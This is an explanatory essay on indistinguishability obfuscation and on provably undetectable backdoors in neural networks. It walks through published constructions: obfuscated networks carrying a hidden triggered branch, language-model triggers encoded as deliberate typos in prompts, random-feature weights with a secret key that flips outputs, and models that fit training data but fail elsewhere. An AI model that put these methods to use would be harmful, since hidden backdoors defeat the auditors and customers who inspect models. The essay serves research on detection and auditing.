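| x | y | z | y or z | **x and (y or z)** | x and y | x and z | **(x and y) or (x and z)** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
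| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The circuit for "x and (y or z)" has two gates and the other has three, so we pad the smaller one with a gate that changes nothing, such as one that combines the output with itself. If someone then obfuscates one of the circuits and gives the result to an observer, she cannot tell which one it came from, even if she knows both circuits in full.

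An obfuscator that meets this definition is easy to describe if running time doesn't matter. It goes through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order, checks each one against the truth table, and outputs the first that matches. It outputs the same circuit for both loan circuits, so even an observer with unlimited time can't tell which one the bank wrote. For three inputs and three gates, a laptop could do this almost instantly. But the number of rows in the truth table doubles with every added input, and the number of circuits to check also grows exponentially with their size.

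The output of this slow obfuscator may well be the plainest circuit for the job, which is what someone trying to decompile the program would want. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, then the smallest equivalent circuit can be found efficiently. In that case iO exists, although one-way functions, and with them most of cryptography, do not. So iO alone does not make any secret hard to find, and an argument that uses it to hide one also needs a one-way function.

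### The best that any obfuscator can do

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition that sounds much more useful. They call an obfuscator O best-possible if its output leaks no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for all equivalent circuits C₁ and C₂ of equal size, L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable, so S can get from C₂ whatever L gets from the obfuscated C₁.

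Every efficient iO has this property. The simulator S obfuscates C₂ itself and then runs L on the result. No efficient observer can tell O(C₁) and O(C₂) apart, so none can tell L's outputs on them apart. The obfuscator must be efficient because S runs it, so the argument does not apply to the exhaustive search.

Suppose there is a better obfuscator R, perhaps one designed for a single kind of program. We pad C to the size of R(C) and apply iO to it. The padded C and R(C) are equivalent programs of equal size, so their iO versions look alike. Anyone who could learn a fact from the iO version of padded C could therefore learn it from R(C) too, by first applying iO to R(C). Barak and colleagues had proved much the same result, which they called "competitiveness". With enough padding, iO hides whatever any obfuscator of comparable output size can hide.

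iO can hide a stored password without any special instruction to do so. Suppose a program outputs 1 if its input equals a random k-bit string p, with p written openly in the code. Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps k-bit strings one-to-one onto k-bit strings. A second program that checks whether f(x) = f(p) computes the same function but contains only f(p). After padding, the iO versions of the two programs look alike, so anyone who could extract p from the first could also extract it from the second. But the second can be built from f(p) alone, so extracting p from it would mean inverting f, which is infeasible because f is one-way.

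However, iO cannot hide anything that every program for a function reveals. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered decision diagrams, flowcharts that read the input bits in a fixed order and at most once each. Every function has a unique smallest diagram of this kind, which an efficient algorithm can compute from any larger one. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram therefore satisfies the definition of iO perfectly. For a password check, though, anyone can read the password off that diagram. No obfuscator that must output such a diagram can hide more, but a circuit containing a one-way permutation would hide the password better.

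The protection also holds only against efficient observers. Statistical security would protect against an observer with unlimited time, but Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that efficient iO cannot achieve it, even for very simple logical formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

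### From multilinear maps to four assumptions

For twelve years nobody knew how to build an efficient iO for general programs. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. In outline, they wrote a program as a long product of matrices, with an input bit determining which of two matrices to use at each step. They multiplied the matrices by random factors that cancel in the full product, so that a single matrix reveals little. Then they hid every entry using a graded encoding scheme, also called a multilinear map, which lets anyone add and multiply the hidden numbers up to a fixed number of times and check only whether the final result is zero.

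The scheme's security depended on new assumptions about these encodings, and attackers found ways to learn more from the zero checks than the designers intended. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) lists dozens of papers on constructions from these years. All of these constructions needed assumptions their inventors introduced for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several.

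Much of the progress came from multiplying less. The early schemes needed products of very many hidden numbers. From 2016 Huijia Lin worked with products of up to 30, and eventually of only three. Products of two were the real goal, because bilinear maps provide them and cryptographers had used bilinear maps safely for years. Jain and colleagues reached that goal. Their construction is secure if four assumptions hold:

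- **SXDH.** This concerns pairs of groups in which one can hide a number x by publishing gˣ. A bilinear map multiplies a number hidden in one group by a number hidden in the other, but the result lands in a third group, where no further multiplication is possible. The assumption is that, within either of the two groups, gˣʸ looks like a random element to someone who has only gˣ and gʸ.
- **Learning with errors.** This is the lattice-based problem described earlier, in which every product with the secret vector has a small error.
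- **Learning parity with noise over large fields.** The task is the same, but most products are exact and a small fraction are completely random.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** It stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits, for some fixed τ > 0, that look random even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Researchers had studied all four for other purposes. The theorem requires them to hold even against attackers with subexponential time (such as 2 raised to a small power of n).

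Earlier work had shown that iO follows from SXDH, learning with errors and the simple generator if one adds a special generator whose output requires only one multiplication between private values. Jain and colleagues built this special generator from parity with noise. Let σ be the random input of an ordinary generator G. They publish a matrix A and the vector b = sA + e + σ, where s is a short secret and e is zero in almost every position. Subtracting sA from b gives σ with a few errors. Since each output bit of G depends on only a few bits of σ, almost all of the output is still right, and a short correction fixes the rest. Because s is much shorter than σ, the private input can also include products of the entries of s, computed in advance, so that the remaining computation needs only one multiplication between private values.

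In 2022 the same three authors removed learning with errors from the list, and Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan have since built iO from bilinear maps and variants of parity with noise. Other researchers have extended iO from circuits to programs with loops. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, explains that the size of these obfuscated programs need only grow with the length of the input, not the running time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, by Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), weakens the assumptions for pairs of looping programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular weak system of arithmetic.

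A large quantum computer would break all the constructions based on bilinear maps. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, offer one of several lattice-based alternatives, but the security of these is less certain. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observe that every lattice-based candidate depends on new, non-standard assumptions, "many of which are known to be broken". Assuming that learning with errors is hard, they reduce the problem to the narrower one of obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random.

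There is therefore a reasonably firm answer to whether iO secure against classical attackers exists, but the question is still open for quantum attackers. A network's owner who wanted to hide something for decades would have to worry about both kinds of attacker.

### What it costs to run

The proofs show that obfuscation takes polynomial time, but the polynomials are enormous. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) obfuscated a 16-bit password check with a graded encoding scheme on a 32-core machine. Obfuscation took about seven hours, each evaluation took about three hours, and the obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes. A plain table of all 65,536 outputs would have taken 8 kilobytes and hidden the implementation perfectly.

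By 2017, implementers could obfuscate the logical AND of 32 bits in 23.5 minutes and evaluate it in 77 milliseconds. The obfuscated program took up 11.6 gigabytes. They estimated that an obfuscated AES cipher would take up 18 million gigabytes and need 272 years for each evaluation.

More recent work has concentrated on one slow step. Many constructions first build functional encryption, in which a key tied to a circuit C lets its holder learn C(x) from an encryption of x and nothing else. To turn this into iO, the person who runs the program must be able to encrypt any input they choose. The standard method does so one bit at a time, running the whole encryption algorithm inside a decryption for each bit. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this recursion with matrix products, which its June 2026 revision, the latest, estimates makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

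They also write that iO "remains far from practical". By their estimate, the improved step accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the evaluation time, and decryption takes up nearly all the rest. If the step took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would take more than 30 million billion years. The estimated time may fall a great deal, but making one component 2¹¹⁸ times faster has not brought the total close to practical.

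Part of the scheme runs. The slides for *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) list the implementation's limitations as of June 2025. The code supported only linear operations on the encrypted data, and it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit. The final hashing step was missing, the security parameters might have been too optimistic, and the team had found that it could not prove its first pseudorandom function secure. The scheme also depends on two non-standard lattice assumptions, and researchers had recently attacked a version of one of them. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, targeted the third quarter of 2026 for obfuscating programs with 64 or more input bits. Its roadmap describes this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table.

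The overhead of today's iO prevents a supplier from using it to hide a whole network. But that overhead is not evidence that a universal method for reading programs could exist, because such a method would have to work on obfuscated programs too, however slowly they run.

### What a reader can still learn

Anyone who has the obfuscated loan circuit can still recover its rule completely by running it on all eight inputs, writing down the table, and drawing a readable circuit from it. They cannot find out whether the bank's programmer combined collateral and guarantor before looking at income. In general, if an efficient algorithm can learn a function from queries, iO hides only which of the equivalent programs the author wrote.

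This limits decompilers less than people sometimes suppose. No efficient decompiler can recover the author's own program from every obfuscated one, because it would then distinguish iO(C₁) from iO(C₂). The definition does not rule out a decompiler that returns some readable program for the same function, and the exhaustive-search obfuscator itself outputs one. If one-way permutations exist, such a decompiler must fail on some functions. Given an obfuscated password check, for example, it would have to return something like "output 1 if x equals p", which reveals p. A researcher who wants to understand a network has to decide whether she wants the rule it follows or the particular steps by which its original version followed that rule, since the rule may be recoverable even when the steps are not.

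Finding a trigger in an obfuscated program can be as hard as the password example suggests. But iO doesn't directly guarantee that a trigger is hard to detect, because programs with and without the trigger compute different functions. Barak and colleagues defined a stronger notion for such pairs, called differing-inputs obfuscation. Under this definition, anyone who can tell the obfuscations of two programs apart must also be able to find an input on which the programs differ, so detecting a trigger would be no easier than finding one. Barak and colleagues did not construct such an obfuscator, and planting an undetectable trigger with ordinary iO takes an additional cryptographic ingredient.

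iO also does not conceal that somebody used an obfuscator. Every general construction described here outputs encodings and a fixed procedure for evaluating them, which no programmer or training run would produce by accident. A reader could work out exactly how the evaluation procedure operates and still not know what program it was evaluating.

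## Obfuscating a whole network before it is released

iO hides which of two equivalent programs someone obfuscated, but a model with a trigger and a model without one are not equivalent. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. They prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, a supplier who obfuscates a network before releasing it can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The signature backdoor was non-replicable, but anyone could find it in the weights.

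The theorem compares this supplier with an honest one who trains a network by any method, obfuscates it and releases the result.

### From network to circuit and back

An obfuscator for circuits works on logic gates, but a network computes with real numbers, so the supplier has to convert the network into a circuit and the obfuscated circuit back into a network. The first conversion is straightforward. Kalavasis and colleagues take a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, keep the first k binary digits of each input, and compile the network's arithmetic into gates. If the output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input, this rounding shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 1,000 and k = 30, that is less than one millionth.

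Converting the circuit back into a network is harder. A ReLU network is continuous, so it miscalculates a binary digit of an input close to a point where that digit jumps. Shamir's objection to signature checks relies on the same property. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt other researchers' construction to handle these points. If there are n inputs, the new network runs 2n + 1 copies of the circuit, each on a slightly shifted version of the input, and outputs the median answer. At least n + 2 of the shifted inputs are safely away from every jump. These are a majority, so the median always falls between two answers from copies that received correct digits.

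For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that means 6,145 copies of the circuit for each classification, even before the overhead of iO.

### A dead branch and a live one

The dishonest supplier trains a network like anyone else and converts it into a circuit C. Before obfuscating C, he adds a branch. He picks a random secret seed s of λ bits, applies a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its input, and stores the 2λ-bit result z = G(s) in the circuit. He also stores the verification key of a signature scheme and keeps the signing key. The new circuit treats the leading digits of the inputs as a message w, and reads a string u and a signature σ from the remaining low-order digits. It outputs

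- the value the supplier wants, if G(u) = z and σ is a valid signature on w, and
- C's answer otherwise.

To make a trigger, the supplier writes s and a signature on w into the low-order digits of the inputs. If w contains the first 20 binary digits of each input, no input changes by more than about one part in a million.

The proof that nobody can detect the branch uses three circuits of equal size:

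- Plain is C, padded with gates that do nothing.
- Dead is C with the added branch, except that z is a random string of 2λ bits.
- Live is C with the branch as the supplier builds it, where z = G(s).

An honest supplier releases an obfuscated Plain, and a dishonest one releases an obfuscated Live. Dead exists only in the proof.

The branch in Dead almost certainly never runs, because it needs a u with G(u) = z. G has 2^λ inputs, so at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) strings of z's length are outputs of G. A random string of that length is therefore an output of G with probability at most 2^(−λ), which is negligible. Apart from that case, Plain and Dead give the same answer on every input, so iO guarantees that no efficient examiner can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

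Dead and Live differ only in the string z, which is random in Dead and comes from G in Live. If an efficient examiner could tell the obfuscated versions of these two circuits apart, she could test whether any given string came from G by storing it in the branch as z, obfuscating the circuit and examining the result. The security of G rules this out, and such generators exist if one-way functions do. In Live, the input s satisfies the branch's test, so the branch can run, but no efficient examiner can detect the change from Dead.

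An examiner therefore has only a negligible advantage in telling Plain from Dead, or Dead from Live. Her advantage in telling Plain from Live is at most the sum of these two. Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a network does not help her, because she could do that herself.

Two details of the published proof need repair. As printed, the branch compares G(u) with G applied to the random string, but the argument works only if it compares G(u) with the random string itself. Kalavasis and colleagues also leave the padding implicit, although iO's guarantee covers only circuits of the same size. An honest supplier would therefore have to add at least as many idle gates as a backdoor would need.

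They explain why they did not use a more obvious lock, in which the supplier adds a logical formula that some assignment of true and false values satisfies, while the honest version has a formula that no assignment satisfies. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is a famously hard problem, but as far as anyone knows, only in the worst case. An examiner whose program happened to contain the right assignment could recognize any particular satisfiable formula. The generator avoids this problem because its security is defined for randomly chosen seeds.

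The theorem also makes triggers hard to find. iO hides the backdoor even from an examiner who holds the original circuit C, and finding an input on which the released model and C disagree would reveal it. This protection ends once a trigger leaks. Every trigger contains the same seed s, so a bank that identified one fraudulent application could search its archive for the same bits. It still could not make a new trigger, because that requires a fresh signature. Kalavasis and colleagues write that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, since a reader of the bare weights would see the secret signing key. That seems mistaken, because the circuit contains only the verification key.

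Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by putting a complete second, malicious model inside the one the supplier delivers. Text has no low-order digits, so they hide the seed in the wording of the prompt, for example with a deliberate typo standing for 1 and a correct spelling for 0. They assume that a suitable encoding exists, and they leave out the signature, so these triggers are replicable. The equal-size condition is burdensome here, because an honest supplier would have to pad his circuit to the size of two language models. They acknowledge that correcting typos in prompts, or adding noise to numerical inputs, would stop the triggers they describe, but they expect modified attacks to survive such fixes.

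### What it costs to assume that honest suppliers obfuscate

Goldwasser and colleagues considered this route in 2022. They asked whether someone could plant a non-replicable, white-box undetectable backdoor in a natural training procedure. Obfuscation seemed to them the obvious approach, but they judged the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) too weak for white-box undetectability.

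Their judgement still holds for ordinary networks. The dead branch deals with one part of the difficulty, which is that iO gives no guarantee about programs that compute different functions. The other part is that an obfuscated network looks nothing like one that came straight from training. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this part by assuming that the honest procedure also obfuscates the network after training, so honest and backdoored models look equally unusual.

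Kalavasis and colleagues give several reasons why an honest company might obfuscate. Competitors could learn from a model's weights or reuse parts of them, and weights can reveal training data. If obfuscated weights revealed no more than queries do, a company could give them to customers, who would then pay for their own computing. The paper compares this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code without the source.

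The argument requires a stronger guarantee than iO provides, because code that reveals no more than queries do would be black-box obfuscation, which is impossible for all programs. The comparison with Office also leaves out speed, since a compiled program runs well but a program obfuscated with today's iO is extremely slow.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) mainly criticize this scheme for being inefficient, since even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. They also call these models more contrived than the honest models their own backdoor requires, which have a fixed random first layer and some restrictions on the other layers. They are comparing a rival method with their own, but the facts support their criticism. No company has a reason to slow a model down this much, and a customer can refuse to accept an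 obfuscated network.

The criticism is about how often the theorem's conditions hold, not whether the theorem is true. If companies did release obfuscated models, perhaps because someone had found a much faster iO, customers would have no general way to check the weights for backdoors. Companies could then protect their trade secrets only by making their models impossible to audit from the inside.

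### Models that fail outside their training data

Three years earlier, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021), in *Spoofing Generalization*, had combined iO with signatures for a different kind of fraud. They wanted a model that fits its training data perfectly but does no better than chance on everything else. In one example, a drug company publishes a study together with a model that chooses between drugs A and B. The company designs the model to choose wrongly for some future patients, to whom it can then sell a new drug C. Doctors can check the model against the published study, but they cannot easily run another study.

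Fresh data would expose a model that fits its training examples but only guesses on new cases, since it would get 20 new cases right about once in a million attempts. Moitra and colleagues therefore consider situations where anyone can check that an input is valid but only the supplier can efficiently produce new valid ones. Their supplier's algorithm randomly returns either a model that is right on every valid input or one that is right on exactly half of them, with equal probability. Both models agree with all the training examples. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, and a signature scheme exists in which every message has exactly one valid signature, then no efficient examiner given the model and the training data can tell which kind of model it is with more than two-thirds accuracy.

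In this construction, a valid input consists of a random string, a verification key, and signatures on many short hashes of the string. The correct label of every valid input is 1. The bad model outputs 1 on half of all valid inputs, including the training inputs, and 0 on the rest.

The proof changes both models step by step until they are the same. At each step, the models start to reject every input that contains one particular signature, chosen from those that do not occur in the training data. An examiner who noticed the change could forge that signature. To learn its fifth bit, for instance, she would write a program that rejects inputs containing the signature only if that bit is 0. She doesn't need to know the signature, because the program can read the bit from its input. The program computes the same function as either the changed or the unchanged model, depending on the bit. She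 could therefore obfuscate it and learn the bit by seeing which of the two it resembles. Repeating this for every bit would give her the whole signature.

The hashes are short to keep the number of steps manageable. With 1,000 training inputs, they have 12 bits, which leaves at most 4,096 signatures to rule out for each hash function. Under any one function, a new input has at most about a one-in-four chance of sharing a hash value with some training input. To still be accepted after all the steps, it would have to share one under every function, and with very high probability no new input does. In the end both models accept only the training inputs and answer 1 on all of them, so they are the same function and iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

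Moitra and colleagues relate this to theoretical work that tries to predict from the weights how well a network will do on new data, using quantities such as the product of the norms of its weight matrices. If their assumptions hold, no efficiently computable quantity can predict this correctly for every network. But as in the backdoor theorem, both the good and bad models are obfuscated, even though the correct rule in the construction is "always answer 1", which an honest supplier could publish in one line.

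They also prove a weaker version without unproven assumptions or obfuscation. It gives the supplier more computing time than the examiner, though both have polynomial time. The model is a lookup table whose entries come from a function that the examiner does not have time to compute. In the bad version, the supplier replaces every entry that the training data do not cover with a random bit. The examiner can read the whole table and knows exactly how the model uses it, but she cannot check in the time she has whether the entries are right. Decompiling the model would therefore not help her decide whether to trust it.

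### Scrambling without a proof

Since iO is too slow to use, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that others try heuristic obfuscation, which aims to make code hard to follow but has no proof that it does. Because no reduction ties the security of such a scheme to a hard problem, a new attack may break it.

Some researchers also use light scrambling to keep a user's text private from the company whose server runs the model. Encrypting the whole computation is slow, so they shuffle the model's internal values or renumber its tokens, the words and word fragments it reads. These schemes have a poor record. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, cite one attack that recovers close to 100% of users' prompts from shuffled internal values, and another that reconstructs a model's entire vocabulary after its owner has transformed the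 table of token vectors.

Florencio and Barton tested whether scrambling also defeats the tools of mechanistic interpretability. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, after renumbering the tokens with a fixed random permutation. They compared this model with the standard GPT-2 small on eight prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured how much higher each model scored the right name than the wrong one.

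The main tool was activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt it answers correctly and on an altered version it gets wrong, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer improves. Patching showed the same overall route in both models. The important information first appears where the name "John" is repeated, and later layers move it to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. This was complete by layer 8 in the standard model, but in the scrambled one layers 9 to 11 still changed the result, and the effect was spread over more layers and positions.

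The evidence about individual attention heads, the units that copy information between positions, was less clear. In the standard GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 pushed strongly towards the right name, while head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 pushed against it. When Florencio and Barton patched the scrambled model, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 no longer had a consistent positive effect, and more of the later heads had a negative one. But when they measured how much each head adds directly to the final scores, the same heads dominated in both models. They conclude that scrambling hinders detailed reverse engineering but leaves the coarse computation visible.

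The experiment is too weak to support the first half of that conclusion. Florencio and Barton present the differences as plots, with almost no effect sizes, and their two accounts of the heads do not agree. The models also learned from different text and started from different random weights. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so there is no reason to expect head 6 in a separately trained model to do what head 6 does in the original.

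Renumbering the tokens is also a very mild form of scrambling, because it changes only the order of the rows in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Those rows start out random, so apart from their order, a model trained on renumbered tokens comes from the same distribution as one trained on the original numbers. The renumbering therefore cannot have made the model's inner workings more diffuse, and the differences must come from the training data, the random start or the way the tools were applied. To measure the effect of scrambling, an experimenter would need to use a method that changes more than labels and train both models on the same text from several random starts.

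## Secret directions hidden in random weights

The scheme of Kalavasis and colleagues works only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. The second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues removes this requirement by using a training method that leaves half of every network random. A dishonest supplier runs the method faithfully on the customer's data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the cheating from the finished weights.

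### Learning with random features

A network with one hidden layer computes a list of numbers, called features, from its input and then takes a weighted sum of them. Ordinary training adjusts the weights of both steps. Learning with random features draws the first layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the second layer. Training then only has to find a weighted sum that separates two classes, and fast, well-understood algorithms exist for this.

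Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the best-known version, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. For each of m features, the algorithm draws a vector gᵢ of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It also draws a phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. The classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and sgn takes the sign. Each feature is a wave that runs across the space of inputs in the direction gᵢ. Only the weights wᵢ depend on the training data. With enough features, the classifier performs about as well as slower methods that compare each new input with the training examples directly.

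Here, an honest supplier draws the first-layer weights independently from a normal distribution, so an examiner knows the clean distribution exactly, unlike an outsider inspecting a large language model. To plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, a supplier has to produce weights that look like such draws but contain a secret.

### A key that flips every cosine

A cosine takes the opposite value half a period later: cos(t + π) = −cos(t). The supplier picks a secret vector bk, the backdoor key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is almost exactly a whole number nᵢ plus one half. Adding bk to an input then shifts the angle of feature i by 2π(nᵢ + ½), which is nᵢ full periods and a half:

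cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2πnᵢ + π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Suppose a loan model computes three features of an application, with values 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, and training has given them the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.45 − 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.19, which is positive, so the model approves the loan. Adding the key changes the features to −0.9, −0.3 and 0.5, so the sum becomes −0.19 and the model refuses. This works for any weights, because negating every feature negates any weighted sum. The supplier can therefore choose the key before he sees any data, and the theorem holds for every method of training the second layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

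Adding the key to an input reverses the model's answer, so it would turn a loan approval into a denial. Adding it twice shifts every cosine by whole periods and restores the original answer.

The inner products differ from half-integers by an error that the supplier can make as small as any fixed power of 1/d. These errors add up over the m features, so an input's classification may not flip if its score is extremely close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that, after training, every valid input's score is at least a certain distance from zero. If only some inputs meet this condition, the guarantee covers only those.

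The key can also be short. For inputs with d coordinates and any constant c, it can have only d^(1/c) non-zero coordinates and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each.

This network evaluates the same formula as an honest network. Its backdoor is only a relation between its random vectors and a vector that is not stored in the file, so the weights contain no extra part, such as a signature verifier, for a reader to find.

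### Continuous Learning With Errors

Anyone who has the key can check in a moment that the inner products cluster at half-integers. The security of the construction depends on nobody noticing this without the key. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues had studied a problem of this kind in 2021, under the name Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d standard normal numbers. In one case, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other, a fixed secret vector s of length 1 connects them:

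z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here γ is at least 2√d, e is a small normal error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must decide which case she is in. The vectors here are normal, whereas in ordinary learning with errors they consist of whole numbers modulo q.

To turn such pairs into a first layer, the supplier keeps only the vectors y whose z is close to ½, then discards z. The remaining vectors are normally distributed in every direction perpendicular to s, but along s they lie in thin, evenly spaced bands, so cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes". The backdoor key is γs. In practice, the supplier can sample from this distribution directly.

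An algorithm that could tell pancakes from normal vectors could also solve CLWE. Bruna and colleagues proved that an algorithm for CLWE could be converted, using a quantum computer, into one that finds approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Collins and colleagues describe a later proof that reduces ordinary learning with errors directly to CLWE and needs only classical worst-case assumptions. A detector that worked on typical backdoored networks could therefore be used to solve the hardest instances of a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades.

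The trained second layer does not help the examiner. If she could recognise backdoored networks, someone with a batch of unknown vectors could find out whether they were pancakes by using them as a first layer, training the second layer honestly, and showing her the network. The same argument applies if she also has the training data and all the random numbers the supplier used in the first layer, since those numbers are the vectors themselves.

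Many practical backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which search for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually. These methods miss pancakes because the layers are too closely spaced to change the variance noticeably. With a key of 100 coordinates, γ is 20, so the layers lie 1/20 apart along a direction in which the vectors have a standard deviation of 1. About 40 layers fall within one standard deviation of the centre, and together the layers match the variance of a smooth bell curve to within one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The layers show up only if the examiner projects the vectors onto the right direction, and an error of three degrees blurs them completely.

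Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that does not depend on lattices. Earlier work on closely related distributions proved that algorithms that learn about the data only through averages need superpolynomially many steps to detect the pattern. But an examiner with unlimited time could find the layers by trying every direction. The protection is therefore computational, unlike that of a 2026 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, which is undetectable without any hardness assumption.

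A key that changes fewer input coordinates is easier to find. The proof hides the key in a small number of dimensions, then scatters these among other coordinates that contain only noise. A key that changes 100 of 10,000 coordinates is therefore only guaranteed to be as hard to find as a CLWE secret in 100 dimensions. The theorem still holds as the number of coordinates d grows, as long as the number the key changes grows as a fixed power of d, such as the square root in this example. But a supplier has to choose actual numbers, and changing fewer coordinates of a loan application means relying on a smaller lattice problem to hide the backdoor.

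### The ReLU variant and sparse PCA

Few networks use cosines, so Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second version with ReLUs. The classifier averages m random features and compares the result with a threshold τ, which is the only thing training adjusts:

h(x) = sgn( (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) − τ ).

The honest supplier draws the gᵢ from the standard normal distribution. The dishonest one gives them slightly more variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, along a secret direction ν that has at most about √d non-zero coordinates. To trigger the backdoor, he adds λν to the input, which makes its inner products with the gᵢ spread out more widely. A ReLU sets the negative inner products to zero, so a wider spread raises the average output, which is σ/√(2π) for a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Once the average passes τ, the model answers +1. The backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval,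 but not the reverse.

Detecting the backdoor means solving the sparse PCA problem: given a set of vectors, decide whether they are standard normal or have extra variance along some unknown sparse direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find the direction of greatest variance, but when the extra variance is small enough, random fluctuations in other directions obscure it. Knowing that the direction is sparse then helps only someone who can search all the possible sets of nonzero coordinates.

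The belief that sparse PCA is hard rests on the planted clique problem. Imagine a million people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. By chance, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else has fewer than 40 members. If somebody secretly introduces 100 people to one another, anyone who could check every group of 100 would find them. But nobody knows an efficient way to find planted groups much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

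This assumption supports a weaker guarantee than CLWE does. Its hardness does not rest on that of a worst-case problem, and it guarantees only that the examiner's advantage tends to zero as the network grows. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that cryptographers usually demand more. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂ d tends to zero but is still 10% at d = 1,024. An examiner with that advantage could not prove from one model that a supplier had planted a backdoor, but she could become quite sure after examining several hundred of the supplier's models.

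Goldwasser and colleagues write that they made no effort to optimise this construction, and the classifier is barely usable. By the formula above, its average feature depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so it gives nearly the same score to all inputs of equal length. The key is also of little use. For inputs of length 1, with a threshold of 1 and θ = ½, the supplier has to move an input by about 1.9 along his secret direction. Someone without the key can get the same result by multiplying the input by slightly more than 2.5, which moves it by only about 1.5.

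### What the cosine key is worth

The cosine construction has a similar weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that anyone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for this classifier than the supplier can with it.

The formula suggests why. Each cosine passes through a full period whenever ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ changes by 1. A step of length 1 in any direction chosen in advance changes these inner products by random amounts of about 1, so it scrambles all the features, and the new score is about as likely to be positive as negative. The key is at least twice as long as such a step and usually much longer. Its holder still has one advantage, because the key flips almost every input on the first attempt, without any access to the model. Others have to try several changes and check the answers, or calculate a change from the weights.

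Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. If some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and a supplier could backdoor it undetectably, the supplier's classifier would have an adversarial example near every input but look exactly like a robust one. This reasoning is sound for any such method, but the random cosine network isn't one, because it has many adversarial examples even without a backdoor.

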